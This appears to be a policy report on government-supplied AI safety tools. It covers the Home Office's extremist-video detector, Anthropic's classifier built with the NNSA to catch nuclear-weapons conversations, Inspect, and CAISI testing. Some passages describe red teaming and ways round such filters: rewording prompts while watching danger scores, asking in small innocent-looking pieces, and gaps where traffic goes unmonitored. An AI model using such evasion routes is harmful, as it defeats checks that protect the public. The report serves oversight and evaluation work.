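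If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of war footage in practice, an archive of 10,000 videos documenting the Syrian conflict would lose 100 of them or have to appeal their removal. YouTube's own software had already deleted, as extremist material, videos used in research by Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative website Bellingcat.

### Whether platforms used it

Faculty writes in its history of the project that the Home Office made the detector free to "a host of" smaller platforms, but names none. In 2022 the company acknowledged that law enforcement had been the main user, analysing terrorist content online, and that the major video platforms had built their own models.

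Faculty then tried again through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. GIFCT funded a partnership to offer its small members free access to Faculty's models, which by then also covered al-Qaeda. This was still a trial in June 2023, according to GIFCT's *Unlocking the Opportunity of Technology to Counter Terrorism and Violent Extremism* (2023). In its annual report for 2025, GIFCT (2026) listed four key tools, including a shared database of digital fingerprints but no classifier. The trial may have continued in some form, but none of these accounts names a platform that adopted the detector.

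Cost is one likely reason. Faculty's *How terrorists are capitalising on the cost of AI* warned that the computing bill for running someone else's model can spiral when a platform checks millions of items a day. The original detector took about as long to analyse a video as to play it. For a site with 10,000 five-minute uploads a day, that means:

10,000 × 5 minutes ≈ 833 hours of processing a day, or about 35 machines running nonstop

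The Home Office had offered small platforms the filtering method, but not the compute to run it. The filter itself is free, but at an assumed 50 cents per machine-hour, running it would cost the site about $150,000 a year.

The project may have influenced companies that never used it more than those that did. Matt Collins, then the Home Office director in charge of the work, recalled that showing technology firms a working model turned a stalled policy argument into a technical discussion. His account is plausible, but he had commissioned the model. The Home Office also noted in its announcement that many large companies had already developed detection technology.

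Platforms may stop using a tool after they get it. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism, which helps platforms deal with terrorist content, told a committee of the UK Parliament that over about five years platforms seemed to have largely given up looking for it proactively. A government that supplies a filter for voluntary use can do little about this.

### How Anthropic and the NNSA built a nuclear filter

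The Home Office commissioned a classifier and looked for users after it was built. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, instead helped one AI developer build a classifier for the developer's own product.

A developer cannot easily build such a filter alone, because much of what makes a question about nuclear weapons dangerous is classified. Anthropic described how the two organisations worked around this for its Claude models:

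1. **Testing.** From April 2024, NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude in a secure environment. Engineers call this kind of deliberate attack red teaming.
2. **A list of warning signs.** The NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of indicators that distinguish work on weapons from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
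3. **Building the classifier.** Anthropic turned the list into a program that could judge conversations as they happened.
4. **Artificial conversations.** The NNSA could not hand over secrets, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' chats. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of new ones, some dangerous and some harmless.
5. **Checking and correction.** Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.
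6. **Deployment.** Anthropic began using the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic and announced it in August 2025.

The NNSA thus supplied information and testing, while Anthropic wrote the software and decided what to do with a flagged conversation.

### What the test results can support

In the preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged no harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reported that the test used more than 300 prompts.

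Anthropic's percentages also reveal roughly how many of the prompts were harmless. All the errors were missed dangerous prompts. They made up 3.8% of the whole test and 5.2% of the dangerous prompts, so the dangerous share was:

3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%

If there were exactly 300 prompts, about 219 were dangerous and 81 harmless. The classifier missed about 11 of the 219.

The classifier raised no false alarms in 81 harmless conversations, which is encouraging but weak evidence that its false-alarm rate is low. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have a 44% chance of flagging none of the 81. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* trials with no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 3.7%.

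A false-alarm rate of 1% would matter a great deal in real use, where dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose Claude's users have 100,000 innocent conversations about nuclear topics and ten dangerous ones. The classifier would catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 1,000 innocent ones. ASI tested the Home Office's detector for false alarms far more thoroughly, by running it on hundreds of thousands of ordinary videos.

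The artificial prompts may also have been easier than real conversations. Anthropic said that they were clear examples of harmful or harmless exchanges and that actual traffic was "more complex and surprising". If Anthropic adjusted the classifier to handle certain prompts and then tested it on them again, the results would look better still.

Some press coverage made the classifier sound worse than it was. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first reported that it had labelled 5.2% of harmless conversations as harmful. Axios then corrected the story to say that the classifier had missed 5.2% of harmful conversations. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) gave conversations about building nuclear reactors as an example of what the tool could block, although the NNSA had designed its list to let people discuss nuclear energy.

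### What happened in use

The classifier produced false alarms once it was running on real traffic. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second Anthropic system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. This extra step makes a high false-alarm rate more tolerable, because a person does not have to read every flagged conversation.

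The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the original test because nobody wrote those prompts with the classifier in mind. But the prompts were deliberately alarming, and a patient spy might ask for the same information in small, innocent-looking pieces.

Anthropic concluded that the classifier works well in practice. It did not publish how many real conversations the classifier flagged or how many of those flags were correct, so outsiders cannot produce an equivalent of the Home Office table.

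### Other developers and the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

There is no public sign that any other Frontier Model Forum member has adopted Anthropic's classifier. The forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) mentioned classifiers as one possible safeguard and linked to Anthropic's work, but did not name a company that had copied it. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* says it releases material on this subject only after expert review, so a member could have adopted the classifier quietly.

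The forum's paper, which is about civilian nuclear sites, also gives a reason why other developers might not see this as urgent. Experts consulted for it thought that the main obstacle for a malicious group was getting nuclear material, not knowledge, and suggested concentrating on the security of nuclear facilities. A filter on weapons questions would do more against a government that already had uranium, though such a government would also have its own scientists.

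Copying the tool may be harder than Anthropic's spokesperson suggested. Another developer could use the same list of indicators, but it would need to fit the classifier to its own products and test it on its own traffic. The NNSA's staff spent a year testing one company's models before they wrote the list. They would not have to start over with a second company, but someone would still have to check the results.

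### Tests that public institutes provide

Governments also give developers tools to measure what a model can do. In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, released one called Inspect, which anyone can use and change for free.

A test in Inspect has three main parts. A dataset contains the tasks, a "solver" puts each task to the model, and a "scorer" marks the answers. To test whether its model helps people break into computer networks, a developer could load 200 practice networks, let the model use hacking tools on each one, and have the scorer check whether the model found a hidden password. Because the software is open, another laboratory could run the same test on a different model and compare the results.

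Outsiders can examine Inspect's code, which they cannot do with the nuclear classifier. But using Inspect does not ensure that a test is good. A developer can choose easy tasks, or use a scorer that wrongly counts a partly helpful answer as a refusal, and still report truthfully that it used the institute's software.

Publishing the tasks themselves causes a different problem, because a model may have been trained on them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST, the US standards institute, announced a platform in July 2026 that will grade models on data not available elsewhere. Withholding the questions prevents developers from preparing for them, but also from checking whether they are fair.

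### Government testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models directly. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and President Trump's administration renamed it in 2025. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with it since 2024, renegotiated their terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

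CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers often give it models with some or all of the safeguards removed, so testers can see what a model can do if someone gets past its filters, instead of just measuring how often it refuses.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes what the company gave the American and British testers:

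- several versions of its models, from completely unprotected to fully protected;
- documents that explained its safeguards and listed known weaknesses;
- the scores its classifiers gave to the testers' prompts, as they typed them.

The scores are especially useful for finding gaps. A tester who rewords a forbidden question and sees the danger score fall from 0.9 to 0.6 knows to keep rewording it in the same way, while a real attacker would see only that both versions failed. Testers may therefore find weaknesses that an outsider would take much longer to discover, which gives the company time to fix them.

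In this arrangement, the developer supplies the model and the government supplies expertise, some of it classified. The developer gets free testing that it could not buy elsewhere, and officials learn what AI systems can do before the public does.

The agreements are voluntary, but the government has recently tied testing more closely to release. An executive order in June 2026 told security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a framework under which developers could submit unreleased models. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), the government used this system within weeks to influence how two of the most powerful models were released. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argued that the framework was voluntary in name only.

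The administration finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A developer that fails a classified test under unpublished rules would have trouble contesting the result, and its customers would have trouble finding out why a product was late.

### Who answers for a missed warning

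Suppose someone uses Claude to solve a problem in designing a nuclear weapon, and the classifier does not stop it. The responsibility would depend on where the process failed:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The list left out an important warning sign | NNSA |
| The sign was on the list, but the classifier did not recognise it | Anthropic, and perhaps the NNSA, which checked the tests |
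| The classifier flagged the chat, but the second system dismissed it | Anthropic |
| The chat was not in the share of traffic that the classifier monitored | Anthropic |

The last kind of failure could easily be the most common. If Anthropic monitored a fifth of its traffic, a classifier that detects 94.8% of the dangerous conversations it checks would catch only about 19% of all dangerous conversations (0.2 × 0.948). Anthropic has not said what share it monitors.

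In most of these cases, the developer would be the natural party to hold responsible because it chose to release the model and controls the whole system. A victim would also struggle to sue the NNSA, since US law bars most claims over officials' policy judgements. A defence contractor can request an adjustment when government equipment is unfit, but Anthropic has no published agreement that would compensate it for a faulty list.

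Government involvement might help a developer avoid legal liability. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, warns that legal protections for makers of military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail. The best known of these comes from the 1988 Supreme Court case *Boyle v. United Technologies*. Under that ruling, a manufacturer can escape liability for a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the manufacturer disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

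Anthropic would probably struggle to use that defence for Claude's nuclear filter. The NNSA provided a list of warning signs but did not specify the classifier's design, and most Claude users are not in the armed forces. The defence would fit better if an agency had written the filter, ordered a military supplier to install it and forbidden any changes.

### Keeping a filter up to date

Propaganda changes when its makers learn what a detector looks for. Tom Drew, who led the Home Office's side of the project, expected this and wanted the classifier to analyse the ideas in a video, because Islamic State could not easily change those. The classifier's developers still had work to do after 2018, such as extending it to al-Qaeda propaganda. A platform that took only the original method would have had to do that work itself.

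Knowledge about nuclear weapons changes more slowly, but people find new ways to ask about it, and new models can give more dangerous answers. Anthropic can retrain its classifier at any time, but only the NNSA can say whether the list needs a new entry, because the reason may be classified.

The developer therefore depends on good relations with the government. In February 2026 President Trump told the government to stop working with Anthropic after a dispute about military uses of its models (Reuters' *OpenAI says Pentagon deal includes strict safeguards for classified AI use* (2026)). It is unclear whether this affected the NNSA's work on the classifier. CAISI reached its new testing agreement with the company a few months later, so the order did not end all cooperation on safety. A contract that promised a yearly review of the list would partly protect a developer from such disputes.

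### Checking a filter that relies on secrets

The Home Office kept the details of its training videos secret so that terrorists could not work out how to evade the detector. The NNSA has similar reasons to protect its list. Users have to trust a few people who have seen the details, as with the Clipper chip's secret cipher.

US law makes independent checks of the nuclear filter unusually difficult. Information about nuclear weapons can be secret even if a private person works it out from public sources. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute. The same law could apply to a researcher who wrote realistic prompts and answers to test Claude.

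The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complained that claims about AI safety rest entirely on evaluations by companies or by assessors whom companies choose. That overlooks CAISI's work but fairly describes much of what the public can read. The federation proposed an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* went further and called for permanent examiners inside AI companies, like those some American regulators have in large banks and nuclear plants.

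A national laboratory that had no part in building the nuclear classifier could check it at lower cost. The laboratory would write 1,000 harmless and 200 dangerous prompts, keep them from Anthropic, and run them through the classifier. It would publish only the totals, which would reveal nothing about how to build a weapon. If none of the harmless prompts set off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate would probably be below 0.3%, a far stronger result than the first test gave.

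### When official approval breeds overconfidence

People may trust a filter too much because a government helped to make it. The Home Office detector shows how this can start. A chief scientist approved the testing method, ministers announced a rate of 99.995%, and the makers kept misdescribing that number. Faculty later called it the model's "precision", which means the share of flags that are correct. On a platform with ten Islamic State videos per million uploads, the precision would be about 16%.

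The nuclear classifier's 96% accuracy is also easy to misread, because accuracy depends on how common dangerous conversations are. If one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, a program that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

A developer that believed such figures might reduce its other safeguards. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, and it presented the classifier as an experimental addition to its existing safeguards. Customers could make a similar mistake about CAISI's evaluations. CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations does not show how many models did badly, and a company can truthfully advertise that the government tested its model even if the testers found serious problems.
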